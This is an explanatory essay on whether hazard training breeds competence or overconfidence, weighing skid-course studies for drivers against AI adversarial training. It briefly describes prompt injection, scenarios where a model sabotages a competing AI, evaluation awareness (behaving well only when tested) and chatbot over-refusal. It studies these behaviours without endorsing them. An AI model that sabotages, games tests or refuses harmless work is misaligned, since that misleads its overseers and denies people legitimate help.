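# Does training AI systems on rare hazards build competence or overconfidence?

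## How practice with hazards can raise or lower risk

Hazard training gives a person or an AI system practice with dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary use. A driving school does this when it has learners practise getting out of a skid on a slippery track. AI companies do something similar when they train a chatbot on attacks that few users would ever attempt. In both cases, the trainers reason that real emergencies are too rare to teach anyone much, so the practice has to come beforehand.

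Drivers crashed more often after some skid courses, and the usual explanation is that the courses made them overconfident. *Driving in Rain, Sleet, or Snow?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises work by William Horrey and colleagues, who suspect that drivers left the courses more confident and then forgot the skills. A driver-training subcommittee of the International Road Federation (2014) gave the example of a dark, snowy evening. A driver who once took a skid course sets out because she thinks she can control the car, although her skill has long since faded. Her neighbour, who never took the course, doubts his ability and stays at home.

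AI developers now give their systems much the same kind of practice. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, simulates drives past a tornado, through a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and up to a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, because its fleet could hardly record enough such events on real roads. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that writes prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a web page, email or file in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections. In this method, called adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train it to respond correctly to them. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes training the company's Claude models on invented scenarios in which the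 model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work.

The comparison with young drivers may not hold for AI models, but it raises the question of whether practice with hazards makes them better at handling danger or mainly makes someone more confident that the models can.

### Competence and confidence

Many of the situations in these exercises are edge cases, meaning rare or unusual ones that ordinary training data hardly covers. An elephant in the road, which Waymo also simulates, is an edge case for a taxi fleet in American cities. Edge cases and hazards only partly overlap. A pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume, another Waymo simulation, is an edge case that poses little danger, and a car running a red light is a fairly common hazard.

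Competence is the actual chance of responding well when a hazard occurs. A driver who would recover from seven skids in ten has a competence of 70%, whatever he believes. Calibration is the match between confidence and actual success. When a well-calibrated forecaster is 80% confident, he is right about 80% of the time. Overconfidence is confidence higher than competence warrants, so the driver is overconfident if he expects to recover from nine skids in ten. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measure overconfidence in AI agents the same way. They ask agents for their chance of completing a task before, during and after the attempt, and compare the answers with how often the agents succeed.

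Road-safety researchers use "calibration" a little more broadly. The International Road Federation's subcommittee points out that driving is mostly self-paced. Drivers make the task harder or easier by choosing their speed, and they choose it by weighing how capable they think they are against how dangerous they think the road is. Either judgment can be wrong. For example, a driver may judge her own skill accurately but fail to notice that the bridge ahead has frozen. According to the subcommittee, a moderately skilled driver who gets both judgments right is safer than a skilled one who gets them wrong.

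Over-caution is the opposite error, treating safe situations as dangerous. A car is over-cautious if it brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, and so is a chatbot that refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Over-caution makes safety harder to measure, because a model that refuses more requests is also harder to attack. OpenAI notes this about its own tests and does not count over-cautious refusals as useful robustness. A model can also be both over-cautious and overconfident, refusing harmless questions that contain an alarming word while failing to recognize a well-disguised attack.

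### When a lower risk per trip means more crashes

Exposure is how often a driver or an AI system gets into situations where the hazard can occur. Someone who makes ten trips a year on icy roads has an exposure to ice of ten trips. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, sets out the classical identity that connects exposure to harm:

expected accidents = exposure × chance of failure per exposure

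The identity comes from probability theory, where each exposure is a trial with some chance of ending badly. Exposures must therefore be countable, so Elvik prefers to count events such as meeting an oncoming car, overtaking or taking a bend, since a kilometre of driving may contain many of these or almost none. For an AI agent that reads email, the natural unit might be one message containing a hidden attack.

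If a driver makes 10 icy trips a year, with a 2% risk of a crash on each, she can expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 crashes a year, or one every five years. If a course cuts her risk to 1.5% per trip and she makes the same number of trips, her expected crashes fall to 0.15 a year. But if the course also persuades her that ice is manageable, and she therefore makes 16 trips, her expected crashes rise to 16 × 0.015 = 0.24, more than before the course, even though each trip is safer.

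| Situation | Icy trips a year | Crash risk per trip | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| After it, same habits | 10 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| After it, more trips | 16 | 1.5% | 0.24 |
| After it, more trips, skill forgotten | 16 | 2% | 0.32 |

The numbers are invented, but the change in habits is plausible. According to *What is the effect of skid courses?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, drivers seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads even after a course mainly about preventing skids.

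The break-even point follows directly. Write E₀ and p₀ for exposure and failure rate before training, and E₁ and p₁ for the same quantities afterwards. Training backfires when E₁ × p₁ is greater than E₀ × p₀. Dividing both sides by E₀ × p₁ gives

E₁ / E₀ > p₀ / p₁

Training raises total risk if exposure grows by a larger factor than the old failure rate divided by the new one. In the example that factor is 0.02 / 0.015, or about 1.33, so the driver can make up to 13 icy trips a year and still face less total risk than before the course. At 16 trips, her exposure has grown by a factor of 1.6 and her total risk is higher than before. If the course had cut her risk per trip to 0.5%, she could have made nearly 40 trips before losing the benefit. If she has forgotten the lessons, the old and new failure rates are equal, and any extra trip adds to her total risk. This is the case of the driver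 on the snowy evening, and the last row of the table shows the resulting risk.

The driver may be better off even if total crashes rise, because she gets six more trips a year and may think them worth an extra 0.04 crashes. But other people on the road did not agree to the added risk, and the course has not reduced crashes as promised.

Elvik warns that the two terms of the identity, exposure and failure rate, are not independent. People learn from the events they meet, so the accident rate usually falls as exposure grows. In one of Elvik's worked cases, a driver who meets 30,000 traffic events a year at a rate of 6 accidents per million events can expect 0.18 accidents a year. If exposure triples to 90,000 events and the rate drops to 2 per million, the expected number is still 0.18. Elvik calls this limiting case "perfect learning", in which a lower rate fully offsets every increase in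 exposure. According to Elvik, people learn fastest from events that are simple, frequent, similar to one another and slow to unfold. Skids have none of these traits, so perfect learning is unlikely on icy roads.

Changes in behaviour after training can also raise the failure rate. In Elvik's example, drivers who think themselves highly skilled may follow the car in front more closely. Similarly, a graduate of a skid course may take an icy bend faster than she used to. The p₁ in the formula therefore has to be the trained driver's failure rate on the road, which may be a good deal higher than her failure rate on the practice track.

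Exposure to hazards can grow far more for software than for drivers. Suppose training cuts an email agent's failure rate from 1 attack in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Successful attacks would then increase only if the agent faced more than ten times as many attacks. A driver could hardly find ten times as many icy roads, but a company that likes the new test results can connect the agent to a hundred times as many inboxes within a week. If attacks rise in proportion, successful attacks increase tenfold.

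### Where the confidence sits

The driver on the snowy evening estimates her own skill, decides to go out and bears the consequences. With an AI system, these roles are separate, and confidence can take three forms: the model's stated probability, its tendency to act instead of stopping or asking, and the trust of the people who deploy it.

The stated probability is the easiest measure of confidence to observe, because evaluators can ask the model how likely it is to be right and compare its answers with its success rate. A model that gives a 90% probability of being right but succeeds 75% of the time is overconfident by this measure.

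Willingness to act is a separate matter, since a model may state an accurate probability and then ignore it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a rule for what it ought to do. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering. That is at least zero when

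c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a mistake equals the gain from a success, λ is 1 and the model should answer whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold rises to 80% when the penalty is four times the gain, and to 99% when it is 99 times the gain. The model that states 90% confidence but succeeds 75% of the time would answer under the fourfold penalty and lose a quarter of a point per question on average. Either accurate confidence or a threshold above 90% would have prevented it from answering, so a test of stated probabilities alone cannot show whether a system acts safely.

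Instead of acting, an AI agent can often ask somebody. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and measures whether the agent notices and asks for it, treating judgment about asking as a separate skill from doing the task. Its score combines recall, the share of the needed questions that the agent asks, with precision, the share of its questions that were needed. Over-caution can lead an agent to ask too many questions as well as to refuse tasks. An agent that asks about everything has high recall but low precision, and it wastes the time of the person who has to answer.

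The standard vocabulary for describing how much deployers trust a system comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it can lead to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, for example, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

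Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the effects of both the agent's willingness to act and users' trust in Claude Code, a programming agent. The agent sometimes stops to ask when a request is unclear. By default, users must also approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval, and they do so more often as they gain experience. They may be right to, but their choice still increases the model's exposure, because it takes more actions that no one checks first. Drivers decide for themselves whether to go out in the snow, but an AI system is mostly used where people decide to use it, so even a perfectly calibrated model can end up on the wrong side of the break-even point.

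### The opposed views

People who expect hazard training to backfire can use the same formula. They can argue that staged emergencies lower the failure rate somewhat, but only for the emergencies practiced and perhaps not for long, while confidence rises across a wider range of situations and leads to more exposure. Their main precedent is skid courses for drivers.

The view that practice with hazards can lower risk rests on errorful learning, in which learners make mistakes and get feedback on them instead of following steps that prevent mistakes. Research on people suggests that this can improve performance on new tasks and reduce overconfidence. If AI systems learn in a similar way, failing many times in simulation should lower a system's failure rate and help both the system and its developers identify the limits of its abilities.

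A third view is that the result depends on how the training is designed. This view draws on insight training, which aims to show drivers the limits of their skill rather than perfect an emergency manoeuvre. The International Road Federation's subcommittee agrees. It wants courses in emergency recovery dropped and favours training that improves calibration. Two courses could use the same wet track and teach nearly opposite lessons if one let learners practise until they felt in control and the other showed them how easily they could lose it. AI developers have similar choices, such as whether to reward a model for stopping when it is unsure and how many harmless examples that resemble attacks to include in training.

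The views differ on five points. The first is transfer, meaning whether what a system learned from the hazards in its training helps with hazards that nobody thought to include. The second is whether practice brings the system's confidence closer to its competence or raises it further above. The third is base rates, meaning how often events occur in actual use. A system that encountered hazards constantly in training may misjudge how common they are elsewhere. The fourth is evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is probably being tested. Practice on constructed scenarios might teach this, so that the system behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. The fifth is how developers and operators respond once a system has passed its tests. They may give it more freedom and more dangerous work, increasing the risk by a larger factor than the system's improvement can offset.

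## The case for overconfidence: what skid courses did to drivers

The strongest evidence that hazard training can backfire comes from Norway. In 1979 the country split its driver training into two phases and introduced courses in driving on slippery roads and in the dark, which were part of both phases. Learners took the first phase during basic training and the second after driving on a preliminary licence. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured how each part of the scheme affected accident risk.

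In the first phase, neither the courses nor the preliminary licence had any effect. In the second phase, the dark-driving course lowered accident risk for a couple of years, while the slippery-road course raised it. Both effects appeared only among men.

The opposite results of the two courses suggest that something in the skid course itself made men crash more. If they had crashed more simply because another visit to driving school made them feel like finished drivers, the dark-driving course should have had the same effect, but men crashed less after it. However, Glad examined five parts of the scheme, the licence period and four courses. If he tested each one separately for men and women at the usual 5% threshold, he made ten comparisons. Even if nothing in the scheme had any effect, ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive and a 9% chance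 of producing two or more. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the pair of findings, though not a negligible one.

According to *Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008), Glad suggested that the course, which concentrated on improving drivers' handling skills, may have left men overconfident in those skills and less wary of slippery roads, so that they drove more riskily.

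Christensen and Glad (1996) studied a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. They first compared drivers who had taken the course with drivers who had not, and found a significantly higher accident risk among those who had. This comparison can mislead, because the two groups may differ in their routes or ability. They therefore also compared each group's accident risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry roads. If the graduates were simply worse drivers, they should have had more accidents on dry roads too, and much of the difference would cancel out. Finally, they used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how the odds of an accident varied with factors including the course.

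The second and third methods also pointed to an increase, but only the first and crudest gave a significant result. All three analyzed the same course, so they are not independent confirmations. Christensen and Glad were uncertain whether the course raised accident risk, but wrote that "a conclusion of no reduction is uncontentious".

The most often quoted figures come from a meta-analysis. According to the International Road Federation's driver-training subcommittee, Elvik, Høye, Vaa and Sørensen (2009) pooled six studies of courses in special skills such as skid recovery and emergency swerving. Every type of course seemed to raise crash rates, with increases ranging from 12% for drivers of passenger cars to 45% for ambulance drivers. The subcommittee gives no confidence intervals, and each figure must rest on very few studies, since the six cover several kinds of driver. The six also probably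 include the Norwegian work above, in which case the pooled result is not a separate confirmation of it.

Private drivers can stay at home when it snows, but ambulance drivers have to answer the call. If the 45% figure for ambulance drivers is real, it can hardly come from extra trips on icy roads, so it must come from how they drive once they are out, most likely from their speed. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on run-off-the-road accident with an ambulance on E18 in Holmestrand* (2024) describes a crash in which an ambulance going too fast for the conditions lost its grip. The investigators noted that drivers of such ambulances, in practice, get no supervised slippery-road training in that type of vehicle. The crash could support the case for more training, since a driver who had felt the vehicle slide might have slowed down, but the meta-analysis suggests that training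 might instead have made him confident that he could control a slide.

Results from other countries are less alarming, but they don't show a benefit either. According to SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. *Training to Counteract Skid Accidents*, the outline of a Swedish research programme, mentions several studies in which skid training did not help. In Australia, Christie's *The effectiveness of driver training as a road safety measure* warns that teaching skid control to learners may increase their crash risk, particularly among young men, the same group as in Glad's result.

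### Why a course might cause crashes

The driver on the snowy evening illustrates the standard explanation, given by Mayhew and Simpson (2002) and quoted at length by the International Road Federation's subcommittee. Drivers seldom need what they learned on the track, so within a year or two they may have lost the skill or may use it in the wrong situation. But they keep their confidence and lose some of their normal caution.

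Fading skill can explain why a course doesn't help, but not why it does harm. For crashes to rise, graduates must also drive on ice more often or drive less carefully, and it is harder to prove that confidence causes this.

Drivers may also never have learned the skill. In an emergency people react by reflex, and in a skid the reflex is often wrong. The subcommittee argues that without massed practice a driver will do the wrong thing even while knowing it is wrong. SWOV similarly argues that short courses cannot make complex and sometimes counterintuitive actions automatic, yet the people who took them believe they have mastered the skill.

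A course can raise crashes by getting people driving sooner, without making them overconfident. The best example comes from driver education rather than skid training. *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) describes a large American trial of high-school driver education that ran from 1977 to 1983. The first analysts found no overall effect on crashes per student, and for the first six months the trained students had fewer crashes per licensed driver. Later analysts noticed that the trained students had got their licences sooner. After taking the extra driving into account, they concluded that the trained group was significantly more likely to crash, counted per student. The earlier start can explain this result without assuming that the teenagers overrated their driving.

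### What happens to confidence on the track

The best direct test of the overconfidence explanation is an experiment by Gregersen (1996) at a driving practice area in Stockholm. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups and gave each half an hour in a car with equipment that imitates a slippery road. Instructors trained the "skill" group to brake and steer around an obstacle in an emergency as well as possible. They tried to show the "insight" group that their ability to do this was limited and unpredictable. A week later, Gregersen tested how well the learners could perform the manoeuvre and how well they thought they could.

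The skill group rated their ability higher than the insight group rated theirs, but Gregersen found no difference in their actual ability. The International Road Federation's subcommittee considers this evidence that the overconfidence explanation is more than speculation.

The experiment supports the link from skill training to overestimation, and random assignment makes that link more credible than anything in the crash studies does. But Gregersen compared two kinds of training with each other, not with no training, so the drill may have raised confidence or the insight lesson may have lowered it. With about 26 people in each group, he could easily have missed a moderate difference in skill. A week is too short to test whether skill fades over a year or two, and he measured performance on a track, not crashes.

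Later work suggests that instructors have trouble keeping learners' confidence down even when they try. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg followed 169 Norwegian learners. Of these, 71 took the ordinary track course and 98 took a version that instructors adapted to each learner's attitudes. In the adapted version, instructors typically put thrill-seekers and risk-takers in the car that would fail a braking demonstration, to lower their confidence, and cautious learners in the car that would succeed, to build theirs up. Confidence rose after both courses and in every type of learner. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg think the rise could come from attending any course, or just from more driving practice.

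The same study compared accidents over the next one to two years. Per kilometre driven, learners on the adapted course had 1.28 times as many accidents on slippery roads as those on the ordinary course, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.84. For accidents of all kinds, the ratio was 0.94, again with a wide interval. The study recorded too few accidents to show which course was safer, or whether either was better than no course.

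Learners can also take away a different lesson from the one the instructor meant to teach. A survey in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden found that skid instructors considered anticipation more important than manoeuvring, whereas students who had just finished the courses thought the two equally important. The International Road Federation's subcommittee describes a Dutch course for licensed drivers that aimed to show them how easily a car skids and how little they could do about it. Participants drove more cautiously afterwards at one of its two sites but took more risks at the other. The instructors at the second site did not believe in the approach and would rather have taught skid recovery, which may explain the difference, though two sites are too few to be sure.

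### What a randomised offer can show

Neither Glad nor Christensen and Glad could assume that trained and untrained drivers were otherwise alike. Farmer and Wells, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with this by choosing at random which drivers to offer training. They offered a free 90-minute course on skids to 1,481 of 2,976 teenagers aged 16 and 17 who had just finished basic driver education at one school in Maryland. The course took place in an empty car park, in a car whose frame an instructor could raise hydraulically so that the tyres lost grip at only 10 to 20 miles per hour. Farmer and Wells then used official records to count crashes until the end of 2013.

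Police recorded 100 crashes in each group. The rate was 8.7 per 100,000 days for teenagers who were offered the course and 8.6 for those who were not, a relative rate of 1.01 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.34). But only 234 of the 1,481 teenagers offered the course (16%) completed it.

The figure of 1.01 is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone who was offered the course with everyone who was not, even though most of those offered it never took it. The lottery balanced only these two groups. Teenagers who accept a safety course may be more careful than those who turn it down, so comparing graduates with everyone else would mix the effect of the course with any difference in how careful they already were. By keeping the groups whole, Farmer and Wells avoided this problem and could fairly estimate what would happen if an authority offered such a course to everybody for free. They found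 no measurable change in crashes.

The estimate is very weak evidence of how the course affects those who take it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 16% who took it would otherwise have crashed as often as the rest. If the course had eliminated their crashes, the relative rate for the whole group would have been about 0.84. If it had tripled their crashes, the rate would have been about 1.32. Both values lie inside the interval, so the trial cannot rule out either effect. A 12% increase in crashes among graduates would have raised the overall rate by only about 2%.

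Farmer and Wells tried two ways around the low uptake. The first, the method of instrumental variables, scales up the difference between the groups:

effect of the course = (T − C) / (p_T − p_C)

T and C are the crash rates with and without the offer, and p_T and p_C are the shares of each group that took the course. p_C is not zero because 1.4% of the control group took the course on their own. Before rounding, the crash rates differ by about 0.08 per 100,000 days. Dividing this by 0.144 (0.158 − 0.014) gives about 0.54, which is 6% of the control rate. The division multiplies both the effect and its uncertainty by about seven, which leaves an interval too wide to be useful. The second method compared the graduates with 690 control drivers from socially similar neighbourhoods. It produced the most favourable figure, but it no longer relied on the lottery to make the groups comparable, and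 even teenagers on the same street can differ a good deal in caution.

| Method | Who is compared | Relative crash rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | Everyone with the offer and everyone without it | 1.01 | 0.76 to 1.34 |
| Instrumental variables | The same groups, scaled for low uptake | 1.06 | 0.15 to 7.59 |
| Matching | Graduates and similar control drivers | 0.73 | 0.38 to 1.39 |

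Better uptake is possible. In a similar experiment in Portland, Oregon, in 1991, 622 of 1,018 students volunteered, perhaps because their own school instructors recruited them and the schools drove them to the track. Even with full uptake, though, a trial needs a great many crashes to detect a modest effect. Farmer and Wells take the variance of the logarithm of a crash rate to be about one divided by the number of crashes. With 100 crashes in each group, the standard error is

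√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14

and that alone stretches the 95% interval from roughly a quarter below the estimate to a third above it. For a 12% increase to fall just outside the range of chance, each group would need about 600 crashes, and even a trial of that size would detect a true 12% increase only half the time.

Farmer and Wells saw no sign of overconfidence in a later survey of the trial's drivers, which about a third of those invited answered. Graduates of the skid course rated their driving about as highly as the control group did (5.72 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale), and they rated hard braking in rain and snow as slightly more dangerous. However, the instructors had stressed avoiding skids over recovering from them, so the course was closer to Gregersen's insight lesson than to the Norwegian one. Such a course could well be harmless while recovery training is not, and SWOV draws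 much the same distinction.

A second randomised trial had a similar result. In *Effects of Defensive Vehicle Handling Training on Novice Driver Safety*, Stanley and Mueller (2010) followed 347 teenagers in Montana for four years. About half attended a workshop of roughly nine hours that included practice in a skid car. The trained group reported significantly fewer traffic citations in the first two years, but the difference was no longer significant once Stanley and Mueller adjusted for how much people drove. They also found no significant difference in collisions or near misses after the same adjustment.

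That adjustment is standard practice, and it shows whether training makes an hour of driving safer. But it also hides one of the main ways overconfidence could do harm. If a course persuades people to drive more, the extra crashes don't show up in a rate per hour. In terms of the formula from the first section, Stanley and Mueller looked for a change in p, the failure rate, and set aside any change in E, the exposure. Their figures, from only 347 drivers, are weak evidence that the trained teenagers drove less, not more, which would count against the overconfidence view.

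### The Finnish reform

Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990, which gave researchers a much larger comparison. They posted a questionnaire to 41,000 new drivers chosen at random from the official licence register, half licensed in 1989, before the change, and half in 1990, after it. The questionnaire covered how much they drove and what accidents they had had between 6 and 18 months after getting a licence. Of those who received it, 74.7% returned it, giving about 30,600 replies. Accidents on slippery roads were as common after the reform as before it, among both men and women.

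The researchers also surveyed 1,300 drivers about their skills and worries, once just after they got their licences and again six months to a year later. As the overconfidence argument predicts, drivers who had taken the new course were more confident of their skills on slippery roads and less afraid of driving on them. But the predicted rise in crashes did not occur in Finland. The researchers argued that confidence is not necessarily dangerous, because safety depends on how drivers use their skills and for what purpose.

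The Finnish study's design has two strengths. The course was compulsory, so cautious people could not select themselves into training as they could in Maryland. The researchers also compared both groups over the same months after licensing, which matters because new drivers improve quickly. *Driver training, extensive practice driving and mechanisms* (Hesjevoll, Nævestad and Blom, 2023) cites earlier studies in which accident risk fell by almost 50% in the first ten months. Comparing one group's first months with another group's second year could therefore make ordinary experience look like an effect of training. The study also has weaknesses. Drivers reported their own accidents, a quarter did not reply, and a mild winter in one of the two periods could have hidden an effect.

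Accounts of the Finnish result conflict. The International Road Federation's subcommittee lists Finland as a second country where compulsory skid-recovery training had an adverse effect. It cites a 1992 report in Finnish by Keskinen, Hatakka, Katila and Laapotti but gives no figure. SWOV lists Finland among three countries where the effect was absent or adverse, but doesn't say which result applied to which country. The confusion may arise partly because Finland introduced a second compulsory course at about the same time, for people who had already been driving for some months. That course aimed to teach awareness of risk instead of recovery skill, and evaluators found little or no reduction in crashes after it. "Adverse effect" may also refer to the rise in confidence and the loss of fear, though readers could easily take it to mean a rise in crashes.

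The survey of 41,000 drivers deserves the most weight because it has a stated method and result for accidents on slippery roads, while the subcommittee offers only one second-hand sentence. The Finnish course seems to have made drivers more confident without detectably changing how often they crashed on slippery roads, so Finland does not belong on a list of countries where skid training caused accidents.

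A small change could still have gone undetected. Suppose, as a guess, that 2% of the drivers reported an accident on a slippery road. Each half of the sample would then contain about 306 such accidents, and the 95% interval, calculated as before, would reach about 15% below and 17% above the estimate. An increase of 12%, the figure for car drivers in the meta-analysis, could fall within that interval. On that assumption, the Finnish result is strong evidence against a large effect like the 45% for ambulance drivers, but it is compatible with a small one.

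### When more accurate beliefs bring more crashes

Most of the writers above assume that if graduates crash more, they must have become overconfident. A theoretical model of driver behaviour, which its author applied to the Norwegian results, gives a different explanation. Norwegian drivers seem to have overestimated the danger of slippery roads before the course. The course made skidding less likely, but it reduced the drivers' sense of danger by a larger proportion, so they drove less cautiously and accidents rose.

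An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without overconfidence. A driver's true risk of a crash on an icy trip is 2%, but she believes it is 4%. A crash would cost her €5,000, so she puts the expected cost of crashing at €200 per trip and goes only when the trip is worth more than that to her. Eight trips each winter are, so she can expect 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 crashes.

A good course then cuts her true risk to 1.5% and corrects her belief to match. She now values the danger of a trip at €75, so she starts making ten further trips that are worth between €75 and €200 to her. She can expect 18 × 0.015 = 0.27 crashes, about 70% more than before, even though her skill has improved and her confidence is now perfectly calibrated. Judged by her own interests, she is right to make the extra trips, because each is worth more to her than its real danger of €75. Any of them worth more than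 €100 would have been worth making even before the course, when the real danger was €100 and she took it for €200.

This complicates the recommendation that driver training should aim at calibration. Better calibration makes people more careful only if they start out underestimating the danger or overrating themselves. Someone who starts out too frightened becomes bolder as her beliefs become more accurate, and she may crash more. A course could therefore succeed by Gregersen's measure, because nobody leaves it overrating their skill, but fail by Glad's because crashes increase.

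Crash counts can't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither can a finding like the Finnish one, that graduates feel more confident and less afraid, since both explanations predict it. They differ over whether the new confidence is justified. Overconfident graduates would crash more often than they expect, while graduates who had only lost an excessive fear would crash about as often as they expect. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to ask drivers to estimate their chance of an accident on ice, then compare the estimates with how often they crashed. Gregersen did something similar for a manoeuvre on a track, and his result somewhat favours the overconfidence view. But his learners had half an hour of practice in a skid car and then judged their skill at one manoeuvre, not the danger of a winter's driving. The lost-fear explanation also doesn't by itself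 account for why only men had more accidents in Norway, whereas overconfidence among young men is at least a familiar idea.

### How strong the claim is

Many writers treat the harm from skid courses as a settled fact. The International Road Federation's subcommittee says there is a "plenitude" of evidence that emergency-handling courses can raise crash rates. It cites the heavy-vehicle course as an apparent example, although Christensen and Glad had called an increase uncertain. Writers also seem to have become more certain about the Finnish result over time. When a surprising finding comes with a good story, people tend to repeat the story and leave out the doubts.

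*Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) brought together seven systematic reviews of driver education. In one of them, covering 21 randomised trials of training for people who already had a licence, trained drivers had 0.98 times as many crashes as others, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.01. In a review of school courses before licensing, the ratio was 1.03, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.08. These reviews were not about skid courses, but they suggest that a few hours of instruction usually changes crash rates by a few per cent at most. An increase of 12% would therefore be unusual, and one of 45% extraordinary. Six studies and a pooled figure without an interval are not enough to support claims of that size.

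It is fairly safe to say that nobody has shown that short skid courses reduce crashes. The Norwegian work, the Finnish survey and the American trials all failed to show a reduction, though the American trials were too small to detect a modest one. Norway's second-phase course probably led to more accidents among men for a couple of years, though this is less certain. The evidence is too weak to support the general claim that skid training raises crash rates. That claim rests mainly on Norwegian courses that taught recovery skills, and neither the Finnish survey nor the two randomised trials found an increase. The evidence that overconfidence is the cause is weaker still. Researchers have shown that such courses can raise confidence, and that confidence can exceed skill within a week, but they have not measured both overconfidence and later crashes in the same drivers.

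## The case for competence: what people learn from making errors

In research on errorful learning, people who try something, get it wrong and then find out what they should have done tend to remember the correction better than people who were simply told. This suggests that preventing mistakes is often a poor way to teach, though many trainers do it so that learners feel capable and don't practise the wrong thing. In one driving experiment, people who learned from their errors also ended up less sure of themselves, whereas skid courses seem to make drivers more confident.

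### Why a wrong answer helps

To study failure on its own, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, needed questions that people could not answer. In two of their six experiments they used made-up questions, such as which peace treaty ended the "Calumet War". In the other four they showed people a word such as "whale" and asked them to guess a loosely related word, such as "mammal". Sometimes people had to try a question before seeing the answer, and sometimes they saw both together. With both kinds of material, people later remembered more of the answers they had tried and failed to produce than of those they had simply been shown.

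Tests help memory partly because recalling a right answer is good practice. That cannot explain the benefit here, since nobody could know the invented answers and the researchers discarded the few lucky guesses. One explanation is that guessing brings related ideas to mind, which makes it easier to connect the correct answer to them. If so, a wild guess about something completely unfamiliar should help much less than a wrong but reasonable one.

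Confident mistakes are especially useful for learning. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that, on a later test, people were most likely to correct the errors they had been surest of, which psychologists now call the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected these errors to be the hardest to correct, because a firmly held wrong answer should compete with the right one. Surprise seems to partly explain the effect. In a follow-up, Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) played faint tones while people read the corrections. People missed more of the tones when they had just learned that a confident answer was wrong, presumably because they were giving the correction their full attention.

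In a 2017 review of this research, Metcalfe concluded that people preparing for high-stakes situations may benefit from making and correcting errors beforehand, when little is at stake. This is encouraging for hazard training, because the surprise of being wrong seems to help people remember the correction. On this view, a driver who is certain that he can stop before an obstacle, and then hits it in practice, has more to gain from the error than a driver who was less sure.

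The effect weakens with time, though. Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people science questions, corrected their answers and tested some of them again a week later. Confident errors were still the most likely to be corrected. But people who had forgotten the correction tended to go back to their old wrong answer if they had been sure of it. A week is also short compared with the years a driver may go before a bad skid, and all these experiments involve facts and word pairs rather than reflexes.

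### Training that encourages mistakes

Error management training applies the same idea to practical skills. In a typical study, learners get basic information about a computer program and then a set of difficult tasks, with no instructions for solving them. They make many errors. The trainer does not help, but tells them to expect errors and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" A comparison group usually follows step-by-step instructions that prevent errors.

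Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 such studies with 2,183 participants. They measured the benefit as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The overall d was 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the error group did better than about 67% of the comparison group.

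| Comparison | Studies | d | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 24 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| Performance during training | 4 | −0.15 | −0.47 to 0.17 |
| Performance after training | 20 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Tasks similar to the training | 13 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Tasks structurally unlike the training | 11 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Against step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
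| Against exploration without encouragement to err | 13 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |

The result for unfamiliar tasks matters most for hazard training, since no course can include every emergency. On those tasks, the effect size (d = 0.80) means that the average error-trained learner does better than about 79% of the comparison group, compared with 58% on tasks similar to the training. During training, making errors gave learners no advantage and may have slightly hurt their performance. A trainer who judged the methods by performance in class could therefore choose the worse one.

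An earlier experiment suggests why unfamiliar tasks benefit most. Keith and Frese (2005), in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, taught 55 students a computer program and recorded them thinking aloud. Students encouraged to make errors planned and checked their work more and controlled their frustration better. These two habits, which they had practised when stuck during training, statistically accounted for their better results when they faced new tasks without help.

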